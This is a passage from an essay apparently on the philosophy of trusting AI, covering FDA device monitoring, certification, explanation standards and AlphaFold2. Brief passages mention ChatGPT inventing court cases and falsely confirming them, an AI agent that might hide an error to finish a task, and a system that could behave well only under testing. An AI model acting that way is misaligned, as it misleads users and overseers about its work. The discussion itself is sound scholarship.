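Medicine has strong procedures for approving devices, but Konrad and colleagues rate it low on monitoring. They report that only 62 (9.0%) of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had documents containing a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is a study planned in advance to follow a device's performance once it is on sale. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024).

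The figure describes what the documents contain. Manufacturers may have run studies that the documents omit, and a device without such a study may still be under another kind of surveillance. Konrad and colleagues overlook this when they later describe the 9% as devices with a surveillance plan and conclude that the deficiency would block authorisation under their rule. To apply the rule, evaluators would first have to find out what monitoring each user of a device does.

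Some monitoring takes place out of public view, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Regulators and manufacturers also sometimes act on problems. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.8% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 were later recalled. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events had many gaps and inaccuracies, and that it did not record some of the main risks of AI devices, such as training data that does not represent the patients.

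Evidence from before a device goes on sale can also be limited. Most AI devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, which may itself have had little testing on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission. They found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they may have missed others.

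FDA authorisation is therefore some evidence that a device performs acceptably, but usually not that it improves patients' outcomes. It is also weak evidence that anyone would notice if the device got worse.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification based on real-world outcomes over time. Its economic argument comes from George Akerlof's analysis of a "market for lemons". If buyers cannot distinguish good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and a company that pays for safety cannot charge more for it. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because publishing a product's weaknesses helps a company's critics and competitors, which gives companies a reason to say little. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates certification. Certification would leave buyers with a similar problem, since they would have to distinguish careful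 certifiers from careless ones.

Schmidt and Blatt answer that certifiers work to recognised standards and under constant scrutiny from other experts. They think people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. How much this helps depends on whether outsiders can get the information they need to find a mistake.

### Users and ethical stakes

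A certificate for a program may not be enough if users misread the program's outputs. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a robot that helps emergency services investigate hazards such as dirty bombs. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced police officer may take this as certain, whereas a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this might wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe.

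Schmidt and Blatt therefore assess the reliability of the whole process by which a particular person forms a belief, including how that person interprets the screen. The same output may lead one user to a justified belief and another to an unjustified one. Certifiers would then have to examine users' training as well as the robot itself.

The required level of reliability also rises with the ethical stakes. In a well-known example used by Schmidt and Blatt, someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then to deposit a cheque. If a mistake would cost only a small fine, many people would say this person knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they may say the person does not know and ought to check the opening hours. Philosophers disagree about whether practical stakes can affect knowledge. A sceptic can hold that the person knows equally well in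 both cases but needs more evidence before acting in the second. On either view, the radiation map has to meet a very high standard before officers act on it.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, concentrate on what a user needs when deciding whether to accept a particular output. They start from philosophical accounts of testimony, on which a good source is both competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. From these two qualities they derive three conditions for systems that generate text:

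- **Epistemic humility.** The system indicates the limits of its competence and does not drop its warnings when a user asks for confirmation.
- **Epistemic access.** Users can inspect, question and contest the basis of an output.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

All three are necessary, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were, which Karnatak and colleagues count as a second failure of humility.

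They illustrate access with a study of three legal research tools, which gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claim, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. For the remaining condition, they describe a test in which models given the same clinical facts offered more complete medical guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician than from a patient.

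These conditions supplement certification, because a lawyer cannot tell from a certificate which of today's citations to check. But they reproduce only part of what makes human testimony trustworthy. A witness who lies can be held responsible, whereas Karnatak and colleagues require only that a system's outputs function as if the system had the relevant qualities. In *Mata*, the court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds, so evaluators would have to decide how much humility or access is enough for each use.

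### Whether an institution adds a ground of its own

A certificate gives no more reason for trust than the work behind it. Suppose two agencies issue identical certificates, one after months of testing and the other as soon as it receives a fee. A buyer who knows this has reason to trust only the first agency's certificates, and that reason is the testing. Jacovi and colleagues similarly treat expert opinion as a route to extrinsic trust. Konrad and colleagues accept that independent review does not replace evidence about a system's mechanism or behaviour. Schmidt and Blatt require certifiers to see a "construction model", which lists a system's main parts and design choices, how the parts interact, and what problems the developers expect. On this argument, institutions only pass on intrinsic and extrinsic grounds that somebody else must already hold. The philosophers John Hardwig and Inkeri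 Koskinen have examined this kind of dependence in science.

The best reply is that institutions also change how well a system works in practice. Suppose two hospitals use the same X-ray program, which misses 5% of collapsed lungs. One hospital acts on the program's output alone. At the other, radiologists quickly read every image and catch four-fifths of the misses, so only 1% of collapsed lungs go unnoticed. Patients have more reason to trust the second hospital's diagnoses, although the program is the same. Schmidt and Blatt similarly regard certifiers as a considerable source of actual reliability. By monitoring a program and withdrawing it when necessary, institutions can also keep trust responsive to later changes in the program, which a single test cannot do.

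Someone who thinks institutions only pass on grounds for trust can reply that patients still need evidence that the radiologists catch mistakes, and that this evidence is an ordinary track record. That seems correct, but the record now covers the hospital's staff and procedures as well as the program. Institutions therefore expand the range of things people can have grounds to trust, without adding a third kind of evidence about the software itself.

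Responsibility can also make it reasonable to rely on a system without making its output more likely to be true. A bank customer who will get a full refund for any error can sensibly accept more risk than one who will not. The prospect of paying refunds may make the bank more careful, but a refund is not evidence that the bank's program is accurate. In medicine, compensation is also a poor substitute for accuracy because it cannot reverse the harm from a missed cancer.

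How much institutions add to warranted trust depends on whether someone can notice errors. Radiologists can correct the X-ray program because they can read the images themselves. If nobody could tell whether its outputs were right, patients would not know when to appeal, the hospital would not know when to withdraw the program, and certifiers could only pass on whatever other evidence they had.

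## Is it a double standard to demand explanations from AI but not from human experts?

Hospitals rely on radiologists who cannot always explain how they recognise a collapsed lung, so it may seem unfair to reject a program because nobody can explain its readings. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that many proposals for explainable AI apply this double standard. If they are right, it is hard to justify demanding an intrinsic ground for trusting AI when people trust each other without one.

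Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to some explanation of automated decisions. They object only to demands for a kind of explanation that no person could give. In 2018, for example, a committee of Britain's House of Lords wrote that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be used unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks. Judges can take office without a neuroscientific explanation of how they reach decisions.

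### The argument from human opacity

The argument has four premises:

1. Human deciders are opaque. The reasons they state do not reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and they often construct those reasons afterwards.
2. People accept such reasons as explanation enough, even for serious decisions.
3. The right standard of transparency depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
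4. Developers can provide explanations of AI decisions that resemble the reasons people give.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI should have to provide the kind of explanations that people give, and no more, unless some further difference justifies a stricter rule.

Zerilli and colleagues describe these explanations using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. From the physical stance, we explain behaviour by physics and chemistry; from the design stance, by how a thing's parts work together; and from the intentional stance, by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be far longer and of no use to them. They think a judge's reasons for a sentence have the same form as Mary's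 but involve more beliefs. A driver could likewise learn from an insurance program that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

Their evidence for the first premise comes from psychology and law. A 2018 review of research on prejudicial publicity concluded that it affects judges and jurors similarly, although nearly all of them try hard to be impartial. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Background Paper JI6* (2021) also discusses research suggesting that judges are prone to many ordinary biases. People may be unaware of their own prejudices and can consider only three or four relationships between factors at once. Courts of appeal rarely correct such problems when they affect a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, because they are reluctant to overturn that view.

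Committees do not always help, since people may accept a reason without examining it. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if they were given a reason, even an empty one like "because I have to make copies". Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a photocopier queue differs from a high-level public committee.

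This evidence shows that stated reasons can be incomplete or false, but not how often professionals give false ones. A judge who cites a defendant's long criminal record may also have read hostile news reports, but the record may still have affected the sentence. Cushman (2019) writes in *Rationalization is rational* that many studies demonstrate rationalisation, in which people act first and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. This establishes that rationalisation happens, but not that human and artificial decision-makers are equally opaque.

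Hidden bias in judges could also be a reason to check judges more closely. Holding humans and AI to the same standard may mean holding both to a strict one. For sensitive decisions such as parole, Zerilli and colleagues recommend closely auditing the results, whether a human or an AI decides.

They consider several differences that might justify a stricter standard for AI. One program may affect millions of people, but a supreme court may too. A program cannot fear punishment, but they reply that people need that threat only because their motives can lead them astray. This reply applies better to a program that calculates risk scores than to the AI agent DeBardeleben describes, which could finish its task by hiding an error.

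Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. They think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would then be little reason to adopt AI that was no better. This is a good argument for requiring AI to be more accurate and fairer than the people it replaces, but it is less clear why better performance should create a duty to be more transparent.

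### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues investigated why people worry more about opaque algorithms than about opaque experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes their experiments. Online participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm judging whether a defendant would reoffend, looking for disease on an MRI scan, or using a video interview to choose whom to hire. They then rated how well they understood the decision process, giving higher ratings in all three cases when the decision-maker was human.

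Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to make people more realistic about what they understand. They rated their understanding of both lower, but the drop was larger for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people have a stronger illusion of understanding human decisions than algorithmic ones.

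The researchers ran two more experiments to find the cause. When they told participants that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk, participants felt they understood the human expert better, but their ratings of the algorithm did not change. Thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made participants feel they understood the radiologist less, while thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. People apparently assume that experts think much as they would themselves.

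These results help explain public attitudes, but they don't settle which standard is right. Someone who learns that he understands doctors less well than he thought could demand less explanation from software or more from doctors. People may also be able to predict decisions they cannot explain. A job applicant may not know how a recruiter weighs qualifications and still know that insulting her would hurt his chances.

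Bonezzi and colleagues argue that stricter transparency rules for algorithms that are more accurate than people may harm society. If, hypothetically, a program missed 4 cancers per 1,000 scans and radiologists missed 6, a hospital that rejected the program because it couldn't be explained would miss 2 more cancers per 1,000 scans. Young points out that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate, which its supporters have to provide for each field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that AI tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions in criminal courts, and call for more research on how well the tools perform, including direct comparisons between AI and people.

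Explanations can also change how fair a decision seems. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons considerably narrowed the difference in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. But a persuasive reason from either a human or an AI system can make an unfair decision seem fair.

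### Design flaws and networks without stateable reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for AI in two kinds of situation. One is a failure caused by a system's design. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. An automated system that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That explanation would not help anyone prevent another crash, because engineers needed to know that a single faulty sensor could make the system push the nose down.

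People malfunction as well. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of a patient whose neurological disorder causes involuntary swearing, which a doctor would attribute to the disorder rather than a wish to insult anyone. But scientists usually cannot trace a person's decision to mechanisms in the brain, whereas engineers can often examine a program and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, which means requiring more transparency from programs than from brains. They add that people are more responsible for the systems they design than for how other people think.

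The Boeing case is a good reason to give engineers and investigators a detailed account of how a safety-critical system works, but it does not show that a neural network should explain every output to the person affected. Engineers also specified the Boeing system's rules, whereas the developers of a large network know its architecture but often not what its internal numbers represent. Still, researchers have far better access to a network than to a judge's brain. They can suppress particular units and observe what changes, as they did with the units for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

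The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call "proper black boxes". They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, each for the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities that decides its answer is

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

It may be true that an image-recognition network would have answered "dog" if the second pixel had been blue, but nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, and it may hold for one picture and not the next. Dennett's intentional stance allows people to attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so helps predict what it will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that this stance does not apply to such networks, so people have to rely on explanations of the networks' design until better methods exist.

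This is a strong objection to the fourth premise, that AI can give explanations like those people give, but a weaker argument for a double standard. If nobody can state a network's reasons, the network already fails the ordinary standard that people meet, so a critic does not need a stricter one. A description of the network's layers would also not tell a rejected loan applicant why they were rejected.

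The objection also applies to some systems more than others. An insurance program that uses age and mileage has inputs everyone understands. Language models can generate reasons in plain words, but those reasons may not be what actually produced their outputs.

### Reasons as commitments

Even a false reason can be informative if the person who gives it acts on it later. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues from this that people and AI are not equally opaque. People who give a reason commit themselves to acting consistently with it, and others criticise them if they do not. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience is under pressure to apply the same standard to the next applicant. She may be wrong about why she rejected the first one, but her explanation still helps others predict what she will do.

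Peters supports this with follow-ups to an experiment that other philosophers had cited as evidence of human opacity. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two pictured faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When they chose again later, they kept selecting the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues used a similar method with political statements to lead some people to believe they had endorsed the opposite of their actual view. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

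Many AI explanations have no comparable effect. LIME, a common explanation method, makes small changes to a case, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, all without altering the black box. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity but whose explanation cites age, because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who cited age would tend to give age more weight in later decisions.

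But this tendency doesn't help the applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected. It also makes people consistent but not necessarily correct. Participants in the face experiment stuck with a choice that the experimenter had made for them, and a recruiter who sincerely cites experience might still judge that experience more harshly in applicants from one ethnic group.

Peters infers that people mostly act on the reasons they give, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But few people see enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice an inconsistency, so accusations might be rare even if inconsistency were common. Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than AI explanations, and in 2022 knew of no study comparing how well the two predict later decisions.

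The reasons an AI system states can also shape its later decisions. In a simple points-based score, the stated rules determine every result. A language model generates text partly from what is already in the conversation, so a reason it gave earlier can influence its later answers, though usually only within that conversation. Researchers would have to test how consistently this happens.

Peters also warns that people may trust an AI explanation because they take it for a commitment, and this warning holds up better than the general comparison. An applicant who hears that a program refused a loan because of low income will probably assume that a higher income would help. That trust is unwarranted unless someone has checked that the program's later decisions fit the reasons it gives. Even so, Peters does not think people should distrust every opaque system. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters,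 2024) suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science may be too demanding, because scientists who generalise from evidence always risk being wrong.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that it should be more transparent. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same in everyone. AI systems learn from different data, serve different goals and change quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips in carrying out its instructions, which no human official would decide to do. Hill has a less dramatic concern, that AI will produce new and better-hidden forms of discrimination. He denies that this is a double standard, because he would be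 equally unwilling to leave decisions to a new kind of human that changed as fast as AI and might care as little about people.

The Tesla software that mistook the moon for a traffic light illustrates Hill's point. A driving examiner doesn't have to check whether a learner will make that mistake. A short test is enough for people partly because the examiner already knows so much about how people see and think, and the examiner would learn much less about a program from the same test.

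Hill's description of human decision-making as stable and safe is too generous, given how many disasters people have deliberately caused. A program that nobody updates may also be more stable than a tired doctor. But AI systems as a class vary, so good results from one version are limited evidence about the next. Uniformity is also a disadvantage when 500 hospitals use the same program, because they will all miss the tumours it misses, whereas 500 radiologists are unlikely to miss exactly the same ones.

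Hill's argument supports requiring more evidence about AI than about people, but the evidence need not be an explanation. He says there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if only one kind of opaque AI existed, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as they are. Long observation is an extrinsic ground for trust.

### AI as an expert

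The debate so far compares AI with ordinary human reasoners. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks highly trained specialists are a better comparison. A patient can reasonably rely on a specialist's reasoning even though they could not fully follow it without similar training. Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if they could never understand the expert's reasons. Ross sees transparency mainly as a way to establish trustworthiness, which licensing bodies establish for doctors by other means.

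Ross adapts Hardwig's account into three conditions for using opaque AI where it could substantially affect people's welfare:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale.
- Transparent models cannot practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model adequately in the time available.

The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failing and the harm from not doing the task at all. These conditions exclude many current uses. COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, would not meet them if Rudin's three rules perform about as well. A model that predicts how extreme weather will affect the world's food supply might meet them.

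The comparison with experts has weaknesses, some of which Ross points out. Institutions that certify experts have earned trust through a long history of success, but AI has no such history. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years. But repeated training on old cases cannot replace evidence from new ones, just as rereading a textbook cannot replace treating patients.

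Laypeople also rely on agreement among experts who trained independently. Ross proposes developing several opaque models with different designs and data and checking whether they reach the same decision, but is unsure whether enough such models exist. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models' errors are independent. If three models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 1 question in 1,000. If they learned the same mistakes from similar data, they could all be wrong on 1 in 10, and their agreement would be no extra evidence that an answer is right.

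Another difference is that specialists can question each other. A cardiologist's reasoning may be opaque to a patient, but another cardiologist can look at the same scan and dispute it. Ross accepts that nobody may understand how a very complex model uses its data, in which case no specialist can assess its reasoning in this way. Specialists also have hunches they cannot explain, but Peters replies that these often come from explicit instruction and correction during training, so a doctor may have learned good reasons and since forgotten them. A network that finds its own correlations has no such history, though Peters admits that professional training can pass on prejudices too.

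### Where AI should meet a stricter standard

Comparing AI with people gives us no general reason to demand an explanation of every AI decision. Whether a decision needs one depends on what the explanation is for.

Stricter testing can often replace an explanation when people want one as evidence that a system is accurate. A program that reads routine scans needs more testing than a newly qualified radiologist, because examiners cannot assume that it shares a person's ordinary abilities, and each new version needs testing again. If a program passes and finds more cancers than radiologists do without raising more false alarms, its opacity is a poor reason to reject it.

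Testing is not enough when failures have to be extremely rare. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that no amount of testing could capture everything that happens to a jetliner over billions of hours of use, so engineers must understand how it works and how it might fail. Engineers and regulators therefore need an explanation of the design of automated flight controls more than passengers do. There is a similar case for inspecting a powerful AI system that might behave well only during tests.

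Explanations have another purpose in decisions about jobs, benefits or prison sentences, where people may be entitled to know why the decision went against them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases this entitlement on autonomy, which opaque decisions can threaten whether a person or a machine makes them.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that rejected job applicants are told that their references were unconvincing, but not what happened in the committee members' brains. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe proper consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. On both accounts, AI faces the same standard as people, and an opaque program may fail to meet it however accurate it is.

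People are owed reasons for decisions, but those reasons need not describe a program's inner workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness and for people's ability to contest decisions than understanding how the program works. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) holds that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity also requires a moral agent to take ownership of the decision, a requirement that neither explanations nor tests could satisfy. A defendant could therefore have every reason to trust a risk score's accuracy and still have a legitimate complaint if no judge took responsibility for the sentence.

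## Who has to understand the system: users, experts or no one

A defendant who is told that a risk score is accurate can seldom check the claim, and often the judge can't either. Both depend on people who studied the score, and those people depended on others to collect the data and write the software. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. Most of what anyone knows involves it, so a rule that "somebody" must understand an AI system means little unless it specifies who.

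### Knowing things one cannot check

In 1985 John Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone or checked everything the others did. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sets out the two possible conclusions. Either only the group knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces much of their own justification. In 1991 Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". He meant their honesty as well as their competence, since a competent colleague can still invent data.

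Scientists reduce the risk by keeping records that others can inspect and by reviewing each other's papers. But they then have to trust the record-keepers and the reviewers.

Laypeople have a harder problem when experts disagree. In 2001 Alvin Goldman, who had developed process reliabilism, asked how someone without expertise can rationally choose between two experts. He considered five kinds of evidence:

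- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from further experts
- other people's assessments of the experts, such as qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

A layperson who can't follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them. As with AI models, agreement among experts is weak evidence if they did not judge independently. A track record is often the best evidence, because people can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

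Laypeople can use all five kinds of evidence to judge the people who vouch for an AI system, but some kinds are less useful for judging the system itself. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that people say "I don't know" or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to interpret, whereas current AI systems write almost equally fluently whether or not they have a sound basis for what they say. A smooth reply to an objection is therefore weaker evidence from a language model than from a person. A track record is as useful for judging a program as for judging an astronomer, provided someone kept it honestly.

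### What each answer asks of a layperson

If the user must understand the system, a patient could trust a short points-based score but hardly any neural network. By the same standard, she would have to give up most medicines, unless there is a reason to treat software differently. This requirement protects people from relying on false assurances, but few people could meet it.

If an expert must understand the system but the user may defer to that expert, the patient needs reason to believe that such an expert exists and is competent and honest. Goldman's kinds of evidence can help her judge this. Drivers already rely on engineers in this way when they cross bridges, without learning how to calculate loads. But perhaps no engineer understands a large neural network as well as engineers understand bridges.

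The remaining answer is that nobody has to understand the system if someone has established that it is reliable. Baron gives this answer, and Robertson defends it against Fan. The patient would still depend on experts, because she cannot repeat a trial with 100,000 participants, but she would depend on their skill at measuring what the system does rather than their knowledge of how it works.

### Why an opaque model breaks the chain of trust

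Koskinen thinks that philosophers' best account of trust in science requires someone who understands the tools. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try.
2. They manage this by trusting colleagues to be honest, follow accepted procedures and make acceptable value judgements. Such trust is appropriate only towards agents who can answer for what they do.
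3. A scientist may use an instrument she does not understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Many AI models are essentially opaque, so even their developers cannot fully grasp how they reach their results.
5. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for such a model, and scientists who use it depend on something that they can't trust and that nobody can fully answer for.

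Koskinen concludes that the existing theory cannot explain why relying on these models is acceptable. She considers the models extremely useful and does not conclude that scientists should stop using them.

Step 2 involves value judgements, so the problem is not only one of accuracy. Suppose a network sorts tissue samples into cancerous and healthy. Deciding how to classify borderline samples means weighing missed cancers against false alarms. A pathologist can say which borderline samples she classifies as cancerous and why. The network's developers can set an overall threshold, but the network may treat an unusual kind of sample differently without their having chosen this or knowing about it.

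Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI model could together count as one agent, with the scientist answering for both. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such extended agents only if the human could respond when something went wrong. Responding is hard when the model is opaque. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else the picture showed. A scientist would probably notice if a program labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she could miss a subtler mistake.

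Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor, arguing that people use their own memories without inspecting how memory works and could use a tool in the same way. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections without question, because they know how often memory fails. Scientists also have to justify their claims publicly, in a way that does not depend on what happened in their heads, so she denies that the opacity of human minds excuses the opacity of AI in science.

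Koskinen agrees that a model's opacity is harmless if the model only suggests hypotheses for scientists to test. Opacity matters when the output itself serves as evidence.

Others question the role Koskinen gives to trust. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, disputes the common claim that scientists must trust each other to communicate and cooperate successfully. *Foundation models for research* (2025) agrees with Koskinen that trust belongs to people and organisations, but this view leaves open what makes it reasonable to rely on a model.

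### Taking responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects to step 5. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything that matters to its outputs, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers of opaque models can do the second, and Peters thinks this is all that trust between scientists requires.

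His first example is parents, who are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does even though they do not know everything that goes on in the child's brain. His second is researchers, who, as Koskinen accepts, are not fully aware of their own background assumptions and thought processes. If people could answer only for what they fully understood, no researcher could answer for her own conclusions.

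The example of the child is weak because parents' liability to pay for a neighbour's broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen's 2024 rejoinder, which Peters quotes, makes a similar distinction between AI developers' moral and sometimes legal responsibility for making a tool and "informed epistemic responsibility" for it, which they may be unable to take. She holds that science needs someone who can describe the basis of a model's classifications on request and explain the criteria for individual ones.

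The example of the researcher is harder to answer, and Peters develops it in his reply to the rejoinder. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein deposits called amyloid plaques in one region, describes her training on thousands of scans, and reports that her past classifications were highly accurate. This seems a good public justification, although nobody can be sure that the plaques led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that developers could in principle provide the same kind of justification for an opaque model by highlighting the features that influenced its output, describing its training and reporting its accuracy.

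Developers can also test whether the highlighted features mattered by hiding them. If the model's performance drops, the features were probably important. Developers can also compare several explanation methods and have more confidence in features that all of them highlight. No single method is foolproof, and some uncertainty will remain, but Peters thinks trust can come in degrees that reflect this uncertainty.

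Peters denies that a record of reliability is enough by itself. For scientists to trust developers, he requires that the model be accurate, that experts have verified and validated it, that scientists helped design it, and that developers continue to monitor and control it. The model's explanations must also be understandable, plausible and sufficiently faithful to how it works. So although he rejects full transparency, he still wants somebody to understand part of the system.

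Peters is right that Koskinen's requirement is too strict if it means knowing every relevant step. But his comparison works best when a model uses features that specialists recognise. Another neuroradiologist can look for the plaques on the scan and judge the diagnosis for herself, without knowing how her colleague reached it. If a program highlights a patch of tissue in which no specialist sees anything unusual, she can judge the program only by its training and its record. AlphaFold2 raises the question of whether that is enough.

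### AlphaFold2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape affects what it does. Finding a shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Scientists had deposited about 170,000 structures in the main public database by 2020. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts shapes from amino acid sequences, and its developers have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

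In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's view. Nobody fully understands the network, but Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have established that it is reliable for the task.

AlphaFold2 has been checked in several ways. One is CASP, a regular contest that began in 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published, so they cannot look up the answers or tune their programs to match them. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the size of an atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

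To assess a particular prediction, users can look at its confidence scores. AlphaFold2 rates its expected accuracy at each amino acid from 0 to 100, in a score called pLDDT, and separately estimates how well it has placed parts of the protein relative to each other. Agarwal and McShan discuss how to use both measures in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2* and warn of weaknesses with proteins that do not fold into compact, rigid shapes.

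The scores are useful but fallible. In one protein, AlphaFold2 gave scores above 90 to two amino acids whose side chains it had positioned wrongly. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin report that its accuracy estimates also varied between models of protein complexes that were very similar in quality.

Experimenters can check a prediction directly by determining the structure themselves. According to Berkeley Lab, a team that includes Thomas Terwilliger recommends this and treats the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". The same sequence can produce more than one crystal structure, which is one reason for caution. But Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that most users skip this check. In drug discovery, for instance, researchers have used predicted structures to generate candidate molecules and then tested some of them in the laboratory. A molecule that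 works is some evidence that the structure was right, but researchers do not run the test for that purpose.

A biologist who uses AlphaFold2 can understand what a predicted structure represents, what its confidence scores mean and which proteins' predictions to treat with caution. The engineers also understand the network's general design, including some biological principles they built into it. Nobody knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold, and if the network has learned one, nobody can extract it from the network.

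AlphaFold2 is a good counterexample to the claim that scientists can responsibly rely on a model only if someone fully understands it. Scientists still have to trust people, since Ortmann himself requires trustworthy testers. These testers are accountable for how well the system performs, but nobody has to explain every detail of how it works. The case is also favourable because experimenters can find the right answer independently, and the position of an atom does not depend on anyone's values. For the network that sorts tissue samples, an accuracy test would not show whether it treats borderline cases acceptably unless the testers had thought to check.

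It is less clear what status an untested prediction has. Zakharova describes three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be something that no human can access.

She supports the second claim with a lottery example. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing how often AlphaFold is right does not amount to knowing the shape of a particular protein. She gives up the third claim and concludes that science can know a principle that no scientist knows. Her conclusion depends on AlphaFold having learned a real principle of folding, which would be hard to confirm while nobody can decode it. Most users can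 avoid the problem by treating a prediction as very probable, which is often enough to decide what to test next.

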